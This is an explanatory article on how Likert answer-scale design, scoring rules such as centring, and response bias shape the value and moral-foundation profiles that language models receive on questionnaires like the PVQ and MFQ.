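# Likert scale design and the scores language models get on value questionnaires

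## Value questionnaires, their answer scales and how models are scored

Value questionnaires are psychological tests that measure what a person finds important in life or considers relevant to judging right and wrong. The respondent rates a series of short statements, called items, on a Likert scale, an ordered set of answers such as 1 to 6. Psychologists combine the ratings into a value profile, which has one score for each value or moral principle the questionnaire covers. They wrote these tests for people, but in recent years researchers have also given them to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and interpreted the resulting profiles as descriptions of the models' values.

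A rating depends on the answer scale as well as the item. Questionnaire designers choose how many answers to offer (the scale points), how to word them (the verbal anchors), whether to number them (the numeric labels), which end to list first and which end to give the high number (the scale direction), and whether to include a middle answer that takes neither side (a neutral midpoint). These choices differ between questionnaires, and researchers often change them when they write a prompt for a model.

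### The questionnaires

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem developed the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ). His theory distinguishes ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. It arranges them in a circle, with compatible values such as power and achievement next to each other and conflicting values such as power and universalism on opposite sides. A later refinement divides the same circle into 19 narrower values.

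Each PVQ item is a short portrait of an unnamed person, and the respondent rates how much that person is like him or her. One of the power items begins "It is important to him to be rich" and goes on to mention money and expensive things. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) compares three versions. The PVQ-40 has 40 two-sentence items. The PVQ-21 is a shortened version for the European Social Survey. The PVQ-RR has 57 one-sentence items and can score all 19 values.

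*Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the European Social Survey replaced the short version's 21 items with 20 shorter, gender-neutral ones from its twelfth round (2025–26). The answer scale stayed the same.

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) measures how much weight a person gives to different kinds of moral concern. The 30-item form (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2008) covers five: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. It has two halves with different answer scales. In the first half, respondents rate how relevant a consideration is to their moral judgments, for example "Whether or not someone was cruel". In the second, they agree or disagree with statements such as "Justice is the most important requirement for a society." Two further items, one in each half, identify inattentive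 respondents and do not count toward any score.

Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, developed a successor, the MFQ-2, with data from 25 populations. It has 36 items and splits fairness into equality and proportionality. They dropped the relevance half because its items had lowered the questionnaire's internal consistency and confused some researchers, who used that half alone. They also replaced the agree–disagree answers, which survey researchers had criticized, with ratings of how well each statement describes the respondent.

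Researchers also compare models with the World Values Survey, a long-running opinion survey of many countries. Its answer scales vary by question. Some questions offer four worded answers, from "very important" to "not at all important", while others use a scale from 1 to 10 with words only at the ends. A finding about "the World Values Survey scale" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which question was used.

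The official answers to the other instruments are as follows.

| Digit | PVQ-40 | PVQ-21, European Social Survey | MFQ-30, relevance half | MFQ-30, agreement half | MFQ-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | not at all relevant | strongly disagree | – |
| 1 | not like me at all | very much like me | not very relevant | moderately disagree | does not describe me at all |
| 2 | not like me | like me | slightly relevant | slightly disagree | slightly describes me |
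| 3 | a little like me | somewhat like me | somewhat relevant | slightly agree | moderately describes me |
| 4 | somewhat like me | a little like me | very relevant | moderately agree | describes me fairly well |
| 5 | like me | not like me | extremely relevant | strongly agree | describes me extremely well |
| 6 | very much like me | not like me at all | – | – | – |

### How the official scales differ

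The PVQ-40 and the European Social Survey's version of the PVQ-21 share an item about being rich, but an answer of "2" means opposite things in the two. GESIS, a German social science institute that documents the European version, gives its codes as 1 for "very much like me" through 6 for "not like me at all", and advises analysts to invert the ratings before computing any scores. In the PVQ-40, low numbers mean the description is unlike the respondent. Segerer (2025), in *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, used that coding when giving the questionnaire to Gemini 2.0, ChatGPT 4o and DeepSeek R1. R Documentation's *Portrait Value Questionnaire*, which describes a published PVQ-40 dataset, lists the same coding. The reversal applies only to the European Social Survey's answer list and raw codes. Schwartz's own comparison table puts "not like me at all" at the low end for every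 version of the PVQ, including the PVQ-21.

That table numbers the low end of the scale 0 and the high end 6, which would make seven points, but all the other descriptions have six points starting from 1. The 0 is probably a mistake. The table also words point 4 as "moderately like me" where the PVQ-40 has "somewhat like me", so even the standard wording is not completely fixed.

The digits may hardly matter to people. The PVQ instruction that Segerer reproduces is to tick a box, which suggests that people answering on paper choose among words and the researcher assigns the numbers afterwards. A model's prompt usually contains both the words and the digits, or the digits with hardly any words.

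The PVQ's answer scale is also unbalanced, which affects what its scores mean. Two of the six answers deny a resemblance and four affirm one. Schwartz explains that this was deliberate because people in pretests used the "like me" side more often, so extra points there separate respondents better. The European data fit this explanation. Across the 54,673 people in the 2012 round, with answers inverted so that higher numbers mean closer resemblance, the item on treating everyone equally averaged 4.97, and even the item on being rich averaged 3.10.

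The midpoint of a scale from 1 to 6 is 3.5. On the PVQ, this falls between "a little like me" and "somewhat like me", which are both affirmations. The boundary between denying and affirming is 2.5. A model that picked digits at random would average 3.5 on every value, so a reader going by the verbal anchors would conclude that it was mildly attached to all of them, including power, tradition and hedonism. Segerer's transcripts contain a less extreme case. On an item about impressing others, Gemini wrote that it has no personal desire to impress anyone, drew a loose parallel with the way users judge its performance, and answered "a little like me". That answer scores 3, on the affirming side, though it is hard to tell whether it is a weak yes or a polite no.

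The agreement half of the MFQ-30 has three answers for disagreement and three for agreement, so its centre of 2.5 separates the two. The centre of the relevance half falls between "slightly relevant" and "somewhat relevant", which is not a neutral point. Because each foundation score adds three items from each half, the middle of the total is not neutral either.

The PVQ and the MFQ-30 have six-point scales, so neither has a middle answer. The MFQ-2 has five points, and its middle answer, "moderately describes me", is less clearly a midpoint in meaning than in position. The European Social Survey also accepts "don't know", which GESIS treats as missing data.

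### Getting a rating out of a model

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a digit. At each step, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities. Researchers can take a rating from the generated text or from these probabilities.

The simplest method is to let the model write its answer and then search the text for a digit or the wording of one of the answer options. Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023) did this in *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, giving the MFQ-30 to GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. Their prompt listed the ratings from 0 to 5 and included an example item with a rating already filled in. A fixed example rating might have nudged the models toward one digit, so they rotated it through all the possible ratings. They asked each question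 50 times, starting afresh each time, and kept the majority answer.

Other researchers who relied on generated text showed their models different scales. *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024) gave models all 57 PVQ-RR items in one prompt and labelled only the two ends of the scale, 1 and 6. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (Aksoy, 2024) used the MFQ-2 in eight languages, with a prompt that listed the five verbal anchors without digits. The prompt also banned words such as "cannot" and "unable" to keep the models from refusing or adding comments. Aksoy ran the questionnaire 100 times per language for each model. Segerer kept both the digits and the words. Anyone comparing these papers is therefore comparing answer formats as well as models and questionnaires.

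Generated text can also contain no answer. In *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, Andersen and Dichas (2026) first asked six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, for a single number. The Norwegian NorMistral models wrote prose instead, and the small Qwen2.5-1.5B mostly repeated one digit. Results were worse when one prompt contained many items. Only Gemma 4 gave usable output under both scale directions, and it answered only 27 of the 32 items in the normal direction.

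Constrained output removes the parsing problem. The software blocks every token except the permitted answers before the model chooses, so the model always returns a valid digit. But a model that would otherwise have refused, or said that the item makes no sense for it, also returns a digit, and the data don't distinguish these digits from other answers.

Andersen and Dichas switched to first-token scoring, which computes a rating from the probabilities of the answer digits as the next token. The procedure takes the logits z₁ to z₆ of the six digits at the position where the answer should begin, ignores all other tokens, and rescales so that the six probabilities add up to 1:

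p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₆)]

The rating is the average of the digits, each weighted by its probability:

rating = Σ k · p_k = 1·p₁ + 2·p₂ + … + 6·p₆

Suppose a model is given the item about being rich and assigns the digits 1 to 6 probabilities of 0.01, 0.015, 0.05, 0.125, 0.20 and 0.10, which add up to 0.50. The other half goes to tokens that are not answers, such as the opening word of a disclaimer. Rescaling the six probabilities so that they add up to 1 doubles them to 0.02, 0.03, 0.10, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.20. The rating is the sum of each digit multiplied by its rescaled probability, which is 0.02 + 0.06 + 0.30 + 1.00 + 2.00 + 1.20 = 4.58.

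Restricting the output to digits and taking the most probable one would have given 5 for the same model and item. Repeated random draws from the six probabilities would average out at 4.58. So two studies can report different ratings from the same answer probabilities.

First-token scoring picks up small shifts that a single written digit would hide, and it needs only one pass per item. It also discards information, because a model that puts half its probability on 1 and half on 6 scores 3.5, the same as a model that splits its probability evenly between 3 and 4. Rescaling hides how much probability went to non-answers, which was half in the earlier example. The method also requires access to the logits, so it suits open-weight models better than commercial chatbots.

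The text just before the answer position also affects scores. Andersen and Dichas had to end the prompt with "Svar:", Norwegian for "Answer:", because without it one NorMistral model almost always produced "1". They compared four such endings on two models. The ranking of the five foundations stayed nearly the same across endings on Qwen2.5-1.5B (a concordance of 0.963, where 1 means identical rankings) but varied more on NorMistral-7B (0.762). On both models, the size of the scores changed with the wording.

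This formula always produces a rating, whether or not the model has processed the item, so Andersen and Dichas used the MFQ's two attention items as a filter. A model had to rate being good at maths as 3 or lower on a scale from 1 to 6, and the statement that doing good is better than doing bad as 4 or higher. They excluded any model whose probability of passing both fell below 92.2%, the pass rate in their Norwegian human sample. With the scale in its normal direction, three of the six models failed. The foundation scores of those three were still close to the Norwegian averages, because flat answers unrelated to the items happened to add up to ordinary totals, so a human-looking profile is weak evidence that a model has answered the questions.

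### From ratings to scores

The PVQ score for a value is the mean rating of its items. In the PVQ-21 most values have two items and universalism has three, while each of the 19 values in the PVQ-RR has three. Suppose a model answers the universalism items of the European version with 1, 2 and 2. Subtracting each rating from 7 inverts them to 6, 5 and 5, with a mean of 5.33. An analyst who forgot to invert them would report 1.67 and wrongly conclude that the model hardly cares about equality and nature. Both GESIS and Rozen and colleagues then centre the scores by subtracting the respondent's average rating over all items.

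On the MFQ-30, a foundation's score is the sum of its six item ratings. Each rating runs from 0 to 5, so the score runs from 0 to 30. On the MFQ-2, a foundation's score is the mean of its six item ratings and runs from 1 to 5.

Small changes in how answers are numbered can make such scores misleading. Andersen and Dichas coded the MFQ-30 from 1 to 6 instead of 0 to 5, which adds six points to each foundation score and moves its range to 6–36. Their Norwegian respondents averaged 26.7 on care, while the average listed on the original form for politically moderate Americans is 20.2. On a common scale, the two groups differ by half a point.

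The number of items also determines how much one odd answer changes a score. If a model's rating on one item moves by one point, a two-item PVQ-21 score moves by 0.5, a three-item PVQ-RR score by 0.33 and a six-item MFQ-2 score by 0.17. The shorter PVQ forms are also less reliable with people. Schwartz reports the average internal consistency of the ten value scores, on a measure where 1 is perfect, as .57 for the PVQ-21, .64 for the PVQ-40 and .77 for the PVQ-RR. However, adding items reduces only errors that differ from item to item. If a new answer layout raises every rating by a point, the mean also rises by a point, however many items there are.

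### Four choices, one item

A researcher who gives a model the questionnaire item "It is important to him to be rich" has to make four decisions about the answers, none of which changes the item.

| Design choice | In the official PVQ-40 | One way to rewrite the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of scale points | six | 1 = not like me at all, 2 = not like me, 3 = like me, 4 = very much like me |
| Labels | a digit and words for every point | A = not like me at all, and so on up to F = very much like me |
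| Scale direction | rising from "not like me at all" | 1 = very much like me, and so on down to 6 = not like me at all |
| Neutral midpoint | none | 1 = not like me at all, 2 = not like me, 3 = neither like me nor unlike me, 4 = like me, 5 = very much like me |

The choices are hard to vary one at a time. The four-point version is both shorter than the official scale and balanced, with two answers on each side, so either difference could change the score. Reversing the direction changes both the order of the list and the digit that goes with each answer, and an experimenter can separate the two effects only by changing one without the other. The midpoint is the hardest to vary on its own. Inserting a neutral answer among the six official ones where its meaning fits, between "not like me" and "a little like me", makes it the third of seven points and puts "a little like me" at the numerical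 centre. Putting the neutral answer in the middle requires rewriting the rest of the scale, as the table does, which also changes the wording, the balance and the number of points.

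## How response bias and scoring rules shape a value profile

A new answer scale can change a value profile in three ways. It can move all the scores up or down by the same amount, it can shrink or stretch the differences between values without changing their order, or it can move some values more than others, which may change the order. Centring, the usual scoring rule for the PVQ, corrects only a uniform shift.

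### A worked example

A centred score is a value's score minus the respondent's average rating over all items. Suppose a model answers a shortened PVQ that covers only benevolence, self-direction, security and power, with the same number of items for each. Over many runs its scores average 5.0, 4.6, 3.8 and 2.6. Its average rating is 4.0, so its centred scores are +1.0, +0.6, −0.2 and −1.4. The table shows these scores and how three hypothetical changes to the answer scale would affect them.

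| Case | Benevolence | Self-direction | Security | Power | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scale, raw | 5.0 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| Original scale, centred | +1.0 | +0.6 | −0.2 | −1.4 | |
| Uniform shift, raw | 5.5 | 5.1 | 4.3 | 3.1 | 4.5 |
| Uniform shift, centred | +1.0 | +0.6 | −0.2 | −1.4 | |
| Compression, raw | 4.25 | 4.05 | 3.65 | 3.05 | 3.75 |
| Compression, centred | +0.5 | +0.3 | −0.1 | −0.7 | |
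| Item-dependent shift, raw | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Item-dependent shift, centred | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.4 | −1.1 | |

The uniform shift adds 0.5 to every score. It also adds 0.5 to the average, so the subtraction cancels it.

Compression would happen if the new scale confused the model so much that it picked a digit at random half the time. Every score would then move halfway toward 3.5, the average of random picks, and every gap between values would halve. Centring wouldn't restore the gaps. The values would stay in the same order, but anyone comparing the model with people would conclude that its priorities are weaker than they are.

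In the last case the new scale raises security by 1.1 and power by 0.8 but hardly affects the other two values. Security overtakes self-direction, and centring can't reverse that, because subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change their order. The average rating rises by 0.5, as it does under the uniform shift, so a researcher who looked only at the average could not tell the two cases apart. Benevolence's centred score also halves, although its ratings have not changed, because a centred score depends on the ratings of every other value as well.

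A negative centred score means that the respondent rated the value below their own average, not that they reject it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports raw and centred scores for 121 people who took the PVQ-21. Hedonism had a raw average of 4.31, a little above "somewhat like me", but its centred score was −0.12 because the participants' average rating across all values was about 4.4. Self-direction had a raw score of 4.86 and a centred score of +0.42, while stimulation had 3.59 and −0.85.

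Centring never changes the order of values within a profile, so it did not affect one of the main results of Rozen and colleagues, who ranked the 19 values by centred score and compared the ranking with the human one. Centring matters when researchers compare the size of a score between respondents, or correlate values with each other or with something else.

In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave twenty models choices between two defensible courses of action and scored the models on two cultural dimensions. Changing the role, topic, language or sampling temperature moved the absolute scores by more than 20% of the scale, but the models kept roughly the same order. This is reassuring for anyone who wants to rank models on a value, but it does not show that the order of values within each model would also hold. The test also did not use a rating scale.

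### What centring removes

Schwartz recommends centring because people use answer scales differently, with some rating everything highly and others giving high ratings sparingly. He also argues that behaviour depends on trade-offs between values, so a value's relative importance matters more than its absolute rating. Researchers who work with language models have largely adopted centring. *AI and My Values* (2026), a study of how well a chatbot can infer people's values from conversation, applies it to the PVQ-RR.

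Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, examined what is lost by centring, which subtracts each person's average rating from their scores. In five samples of 69 to 2,261 people, they computed the first principal component of the ten value scores, the single dimension along which respondents differ most. It accounted for 27% to 46% of the variance and correlated with people's average rating at .978 to .995. Centring is therefore nearly the same as deleting the largest difference between respondents.

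Researchers dispute whether that difference is an artefact. Psychologists have usually attributed it to response styles such as acquiescence, the tendency to agree with an item whatever its content. Borg and Bardi argue that some of it is real, because a person who rates every value highly may be guided by values more than other people are. Centring also changes what a correlation means. Borg and Bardi cite a meta-analysis in which power correlated at −.57 with the personality trait agreeableness when studies used centred scores, but at only −.25 with raw ones. The centred figure describes people who care about power more than about other things. Schwartz does not recommend centring for every analysis, and the PVQ-RR manual, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data* (2016), specifies which analyses should use it and which should not.

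The dispute is harder to settle for a language model. A high average rating could mean that the model learned in training to endorse anything that sounds like a good aim, or that it tends to choose the digit 5 regardless of the item. To tell these apart, a researcher needs items on which the two explanations predict different answers.

### Separating content from bias

Personality questionnaires often contain both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. On a neuroticism scale, a high rating indicates more neuroticism for a forward-keyed item, such as "I worry about things", and less for a reverse-keyed item, such as "I keep my cool". An anxious respondent agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, whereas a respondent who habitually gives high ratings agrees with both.

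Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, turned this idea into a model of how a rating comes about:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here x is a respondent's rating of one item, and m is the numerical midpoint of the scale. The keying k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The content θ is the respondent's actual level of whatever the instrument measures. The response bias b raises or lowers all the respondent's ratings by the same amount, and ε is random noise that averages out over many items.

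On forward-keyed items k is +1, so m cancels and the mean rating F is

F = θ + b

On reverse-keyed items k is −1, and the mean rating R is

R = 2m − θ + b

Content enters the two means with opposite signs, while bias enters both with the same sign. Subtracting one equation from the other therefore eliminates b, and adding them eliminates θ:

θ = m + (F − R)/2

b = (F + R)/2 − m

Suppose a model takes a neuroticism questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 5, with midpoint m = 3, and averages 4.2 on the forward-keyed items and 3.4 on the reverse-keyed ones. Then θ is 3 + 0.4 = 3.4 and b is 3.8 − 3 = 0.8. The model is slightly above the middle on neuroticism and leans strongly toward high numbers. A researcher who used only the forward-keyed items would report a score of 4.2 and describe the model as very anxious. With only the reverse-keyed items, the researcher would recode 3.4 as 6 − 3.4 = 2.6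 and describe it as fairly calm.

The same reasoning works for a whole group of respondents. If θ and b are independent of each other, the covariance of F and R across respondents is

Cov(F, R) = σ_b² − σ_θ²

where σ_b² is the variance of the bias and σ_θ² the variance of the content. Where respondents differ mainly in content, those with high forward means have low reverse means, and the correlation is negative. Where they differ mainly in bias, it is positive. Apart from noise, each mean has variance σ_θ² + σ_b², so a correlation of ρ implies that

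share of variance due to bias = σ_b² / (σ_θ² + σ_b²) = (1 + ρ)/2

A correlation of −1 means that bias accounts for none of the differences between respondents, and +1 means that it accounts for all of them.

### Bias in 56 models

Meyer and colleagues gave psychological tests to 56 models trained to follow instructions. Forty-six were open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and ten were proprietary models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and xAI, tested in April and May 2026. They presented each item in a new conversation at temperature zero, which removes random variation from the choice of tokens. For the open-weight models, the software allowed only valid answers.

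Meyer and colleagues used 29 instruments, counting each separately scored trait or task as one. Five were the traits of the IPIP-NEO-300, a personality inventory with 300 items and a five-point scale. The other 24 measured attitudes to risk through questionnaires or tasks such as choosing between lotteries. For comparison, the researchers had existing answers from 20,993 people for the personality inventory and 1,507 for the risk tests.

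On the personality inventory, 40–60% of each trait's items are reverse-keyed. People's forward and reverse means correlated negatively, as the content explanation predicts, with correlations from −.69 to −.82 depending on the trait. The models' means correlated positively, from +.61 to +.81. By the formula above, bias accounts for 81–90% of the differences between models and 9–16% of the differences between people.

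Five models gave the same number for every item. Leaving them out lowered the correlations to between +.55 and +.74, still far from the human range. The correlations also barely changed when Meyer and colleagues kept only the reverse-keyed items without a negation, so language models' known trouble with negated sentences does not explain the result.

The 81–90% figure describes differences between models on one personality inventory, not how much of a single rating comes from bias. It would not reflect a trait level that all 56 models shared, such as the same degree of agreeableness. But the models' estimated trait levels clustered near the midpoint of the scale, so there is little sign that the calculation misses a strong shared personality.

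Meyer and colleagues then compared the share of reverse-keyed items in each of the 29 instruments with the instrument's apparent consistency, meaning how strongly its items correlate with each other after recoding. Psychologists usually take high consistency as a sign that the items measure one thing. The larger the share of reverse-keyed items, the less consistent the models' answers looked, with a correlation of −0.95. For people, the correlation was −0.41. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' Cronbach's alpha, the standard index of internal consistency, was between .85 and .96, which would normally count as very good. On balanced instruments, the correlations between items fell to about zero and alpha became negative, reaching −.52 on one task.

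The response model predicts this pattern. Recoding turns a reverse-keyed rating into 2m − x, which equals θ − b apart from noise, while a forward-keyed rating remains θ + b. If all items are forward-keyed, they all contain the same b, so they rise and fall together from one model to the next even if every model has the same θ. In a balanced instrument, half the items contain +b and half −b, and their contributions cancel. With many items, the bias contributes to the average covariance between items in proportion to (1 − 2p)², where p is the share of reverse-keyed items. This factor is 1 when no items are reverse-keyed, 0.25 when a quarter are, and 0 when half are.

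The pattern also held when Meyer and colleagues showed earlier items in the same conversation, read the ratings from token probabilities, or reversed the order of the answers. Correlations ranged from −0.83 to −0.95 across ten conditions.

More capable models were less biased, but size made little difference among the open-weight models. The correlation between the size of the bias and the logarithm of the parameter count was between −.14 and −.25 and was not statistically significant for any trait. The proprietary models scored 0.23 on an index of absolute bias averaged over the instruments with enough items of both kinds, compared with 0.48 for the open-weight models and 0.09 for the average human respondent. The human figure somewhat understates a typical person's bias, because averaging over many people removes individual quirks. Compared with a typical individual, the proprietary models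 were about as biased on agreeableness and conscientiousness and about twice as biased on openness and extraversion. Ten models are too few for firm conclusions about the proprietary group.

### Why simple agreement does not explain it

One explanation for language models' scores on value questionnaires is that chatbots are agreeable, because developers train them to please users. People also tend to agree with survey statements, and *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of about 10% for the size of this effect.

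Meyer and colleagues found that some models had a positive bias, toward high ratings, and others a negative bias, toward low ones. This counts against a single cause that pushes every model toward agreement, though individual models may still tend to agree. The finding fits an earlier result that *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* describes, in which changes in wording affected models' answers but produced no consistent acquiescence. That test used only 176 questions.

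A tendency to give answers that look good doesn't explain the bias on a personality inventory either. A model answering so as to appear calm would disagree with "I worry about things" and agree with "I keep my cool". Those answers move F and R in opposite directions, so the formula counts them as content rather than bias.

The cause of the bias is unclear, but it is not random, because each model's bias was stable in direction and size. The bias was most stable within one inventory and less stable between different types of instrument, so a model biased toward high ratings on a personality questionnaire may not show the same bias on a value questionnaire.

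### The keying of value questionnaires

The PVQ has no reverse-keyed items. Each portrait describes someone who holds the value in question, such as "It is important to her to have a good time" for hedonism, so a closer resemblance always means a higher score. *Two Short Measures of Values (TIVI and TwIVI)* gives scoring instructions for two short forms derived from the PVQ and states that there is no reverse scoring. The inversion that GESIS recommends for the European version reverses the ratings for every item, so all items are still scored in the same direction.

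The Moral Foundations Questionnaires are built the same way. On the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* form, respondents add up their ratings without reversing any. The MFQ-2 items that Aksoy reproduces all affirm the foundation they measure, for example "We all need to learn from our elders". The MFQ-30's two attention items come closest to a balanced pair, but they do not count toward any score.

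A questionnaire like this gives only one equation, F = θ + b, where F is the observed score, θ is the model's underlying score on the value, and b is the response bias. Since θ and b are both unknown, a score of 4.5 for benevolence could come from a θ of 4.5 and no bias, or from a θ of 3.7 and a bias of 0.8. Adding more items of the same kind or repeating the questionnaire would not distinguish between these cases.

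Opposing values cannot replace reverse-keyed items. Schwartz's theory places power opposite universalism, but people can agree that wealth matters without denying that equality does, and they often endorse both to some degree. In Borg and Bardi's samples, at least 76% of the correlations between raw value scores were positive.

Socially desirable responding also affects the PVQ differently from the personality inventory. Nearly every PVQ item describes something that many people consider worthwhile, so a model that tends to give answers that make a good impression can rate them all highly. On the personality inventory, this tendency shows up in the trait scores, but on the PVQ, the part that affects all items equally is indistinguishable from b.

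### How far the result carries over to value scores

Meyer and colleagues did not test the PVQ, the MFQ or any other value questionnaire, and they leave open whether their findings extend to other fields. Their percentages can't be assumed to hold for value questionnaires, because the bias index depends heavily on the test. In their study it averaged 0.30 on personality instruments and 0.51 on risk instruments. The mechanism is more likely to apply, since value questionnaires use the same sort of numbered scale and lack the items that would expose a bias.

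Centring partly protects the PVQ from response bias. If b is the same for all items, a value's raw score is θ + b, and the average over all items is the average θ plus b. Subtracting this average from the raw score leaves θ minus the average θ, which is free of the bias. This works without reverse-keyed items, and a constant b is plausible because the bias is stable within a single inventory. However, centring also removes the average θ, so a centred PVQ profile can show that a model rates benevolence above power, but not how strongly it endorses values overall or whether it endorses power at all.

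In *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values*, Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues (2024) gave the PVQ-RR ten times each to Bard, Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They asked how well each item matched the personality that the model's creators had intended, then compared the centred scores with those of 53,472 people. All four models scored higher than people on universalism and lower on achievement and power. A constant bias can't produce these differences, because centring would have cancelled it.

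Their evidence of reliability is weaker. Cronbach's alpha for the ten values was between .74 and .97, which they interpreted as good internal consistency. But Meyer and colleagues found similar alphas on forward-keyed instruments where bias was driving the answers. Unless the alphas were calculated from centred ratings, they do not distinguish a stable value from a stable habit of giving high or low numbers.

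Hadar-Shoval and colleagues took negative correlations between values as support for Schwartz's theory of conflicting values, but centring creates negative correlations by itself. Centred scores add up to roughly zero, so when one rises, others must fall. With ten equally variable values, the average correlation would be −1/9, or −0.11, whatever the respondents answered. The 45 correlations in the study average −0.08. Security and conformity, which are neighbours on Schwartz's circle and should go together, correlated at −0.46. All 40 questionnaires came from just four models, so they provide little basis for estimating any correlation.

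Centring fails when the bias is not constant, which can happen because the scale has ends. If a model that would average 5.8 on benevolence and 2.6 on power has a bias of +0.5, power can rise to 3.1, but benevolence can't go above 6, so the gap shrinks from 3.2 to at most 2.9. Centring doesn't undo this compression. In the extreme case, a model answers 4 to everything and its centred scores are all zero, which is at least easy to recognize as a sign that something has gone wrong.

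The bias might also depend on what an item is about. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 questionnaires, including the MFQ-30 and a version of the Schwartz Value Survey, on which respondents rate named values directly. One component explained 47.1% of the differences between the models' questionnaire scores. A constant bias would make every item correlate with such a component in the same direction, but some items had strong positive correlations and others had strong negative correlations.

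The content of the items partly explained the component. Models at one end more readily endorsed statements about inner experience, and models at the other end gave more socially desirable answers. Human ratings of the items accounted for only 22.1% of the variation in how items related to the component, so most of that variation remains unexplained.

Centring would not remove a response tendency that affects some values more than others. A model that avoids claiming feelings could give lower ratings to hedonism and stimulation items, which mention pleasure and excitement, but not to security items. Its centred profile would then look conservative, although the cause would be a policy about self-description. Plisiecki and colleagues did not test this on the PVQ.

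Word ratings provide some evidence on how much models still differ once each model's constant offset is removed. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten open-weight models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 dimensions, such as how arousing or how moral a word is. They divided the variance into what the models agreed on, a constant offset for each model, deviations specific to a model and a word, and noise. The specific deviations averaged 16.9% of the variance, ranging from 4.8% to 34.0% depending on the dimension. Models therefore differ in more than a general lean toward high or low numbers, which gives some support to centred profiles. Morality ratings, the closest to a value questionnaire, had an unusually large constant offset. However, each model saw the original answer scale for each dimension, so some of the specific deviations might be reactions to the scale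 rather than to the word.

MFQ scores are less protected from response bias, because researchers such as Aksoy, and Andersen and Dichas, report them without centring. On the MFQ-30, an upward bias of half a point per item adds three points to every foundation. A model that would otherwise score 13 on loyalty would then score 16, the average for politically moderate Americans, and a reader might take it for a moderate instead of a liberal. A constant bias would not change the differences between foundations, such as those in the Norwegian sample that Andersen and Dichas used, where people scored 5–7 points lower on loyalty, authority and purity than on care and fairness.

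The differences between a model's foundation scores stay the same even if the model tends to answer high on the relevance half of the questionnaire and low on the agreement half. Each foundation has three items in each half, so the two biases shift all five scores equally and cancel when one score is subtracted from another. Using the relevance half alone would also remove a constant bias from the differences, but each score would then be based on only three items.

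## The number of scale points

No one appears to have given language models the same PVQ or MFQ items on answer scales of different lengths. Andersen and Dichas varied the scale direction and the number of items per prompt but kept six points throughout. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025), which covers the PVQ-40 and PVQ-21, also varies the direction but not the length.

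The closest evidence from a value survey is in *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026), a doctoral thesis that compares Google's PaLM models with the World Values Survey. In pilot tests, the survey's ten-point questions produced noisy, unstable answers, so Johnson reduced them to positive and negative. Other evidence also suggests that models answer the survey's longer scales less robustly. But PaLM dates from 2022, and unstable answers on a ten-point scale don't show whether the same questions would have produced more stable answers with fewer points.

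One reason for the gap in the evidence may be that a researcher who changes the scale can no longer compare models' scores with people's. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a new questionnaire that has five points because the human personality inventory used alongside it has five. If the number of points had differed, a difference between the two sets of results could have come from the answer format. The evidence on the number of points therefore comes from arithmetic and from other instruments.

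### Rescaling and rounding

To compare ratings from scales of different lengths, researchers usually convert them to normalised scores from 0 to 1:

z = (r − a)/(b − a)

Here r is the rating, a is the lowest number on the scale and b is the highest. A rating of 4 becomes 0.60 on the PVQ's scale from 1 to 6, 0.75 on the MFQ-2's scale from 1 to 5, and 0.80 on the MFQ-30's scale from 0 to 5.

The lowest number on a scale can be negative. *Investigating End-Users' Values in Agriculture Mobile Applications Development* (2022) describes the Schwartz Value Survey as having nine points, from −1 ("opposed to my values") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). When these ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a rating of 0 ("not important") becomes 0.125 rather than 0.

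*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) uses this kind of linear conversion to turn people's World Values Survey answers into scores on Schwartz's ten values. Each value's score is the average of the converted answers to the questions assigned to it. A question with four answers can contribute only 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, while a ten-point question has finer steps, so the survey can measure some values more coarsely than others.

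The formula lines up the two ends of the scales and assumes equal steps between them. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), which concerns text rating on scales of 3 to 21 points, treats Likert ratings as ordered categories because nothing guarantees equal steps. Under that assumption, "like me" scores 0.80 on the official PVQ, where it is the fifth of six answers. It scores 0.67 on a four-point version with the answers "not like me at all", "not like me", "like me" and "very much like me", where it is the third. A model that answers "like me" for benevolence and "not like me" for power would show a gap of 0.60 on the official scale and 0.33 on the short one, although it gave the same answers both times.

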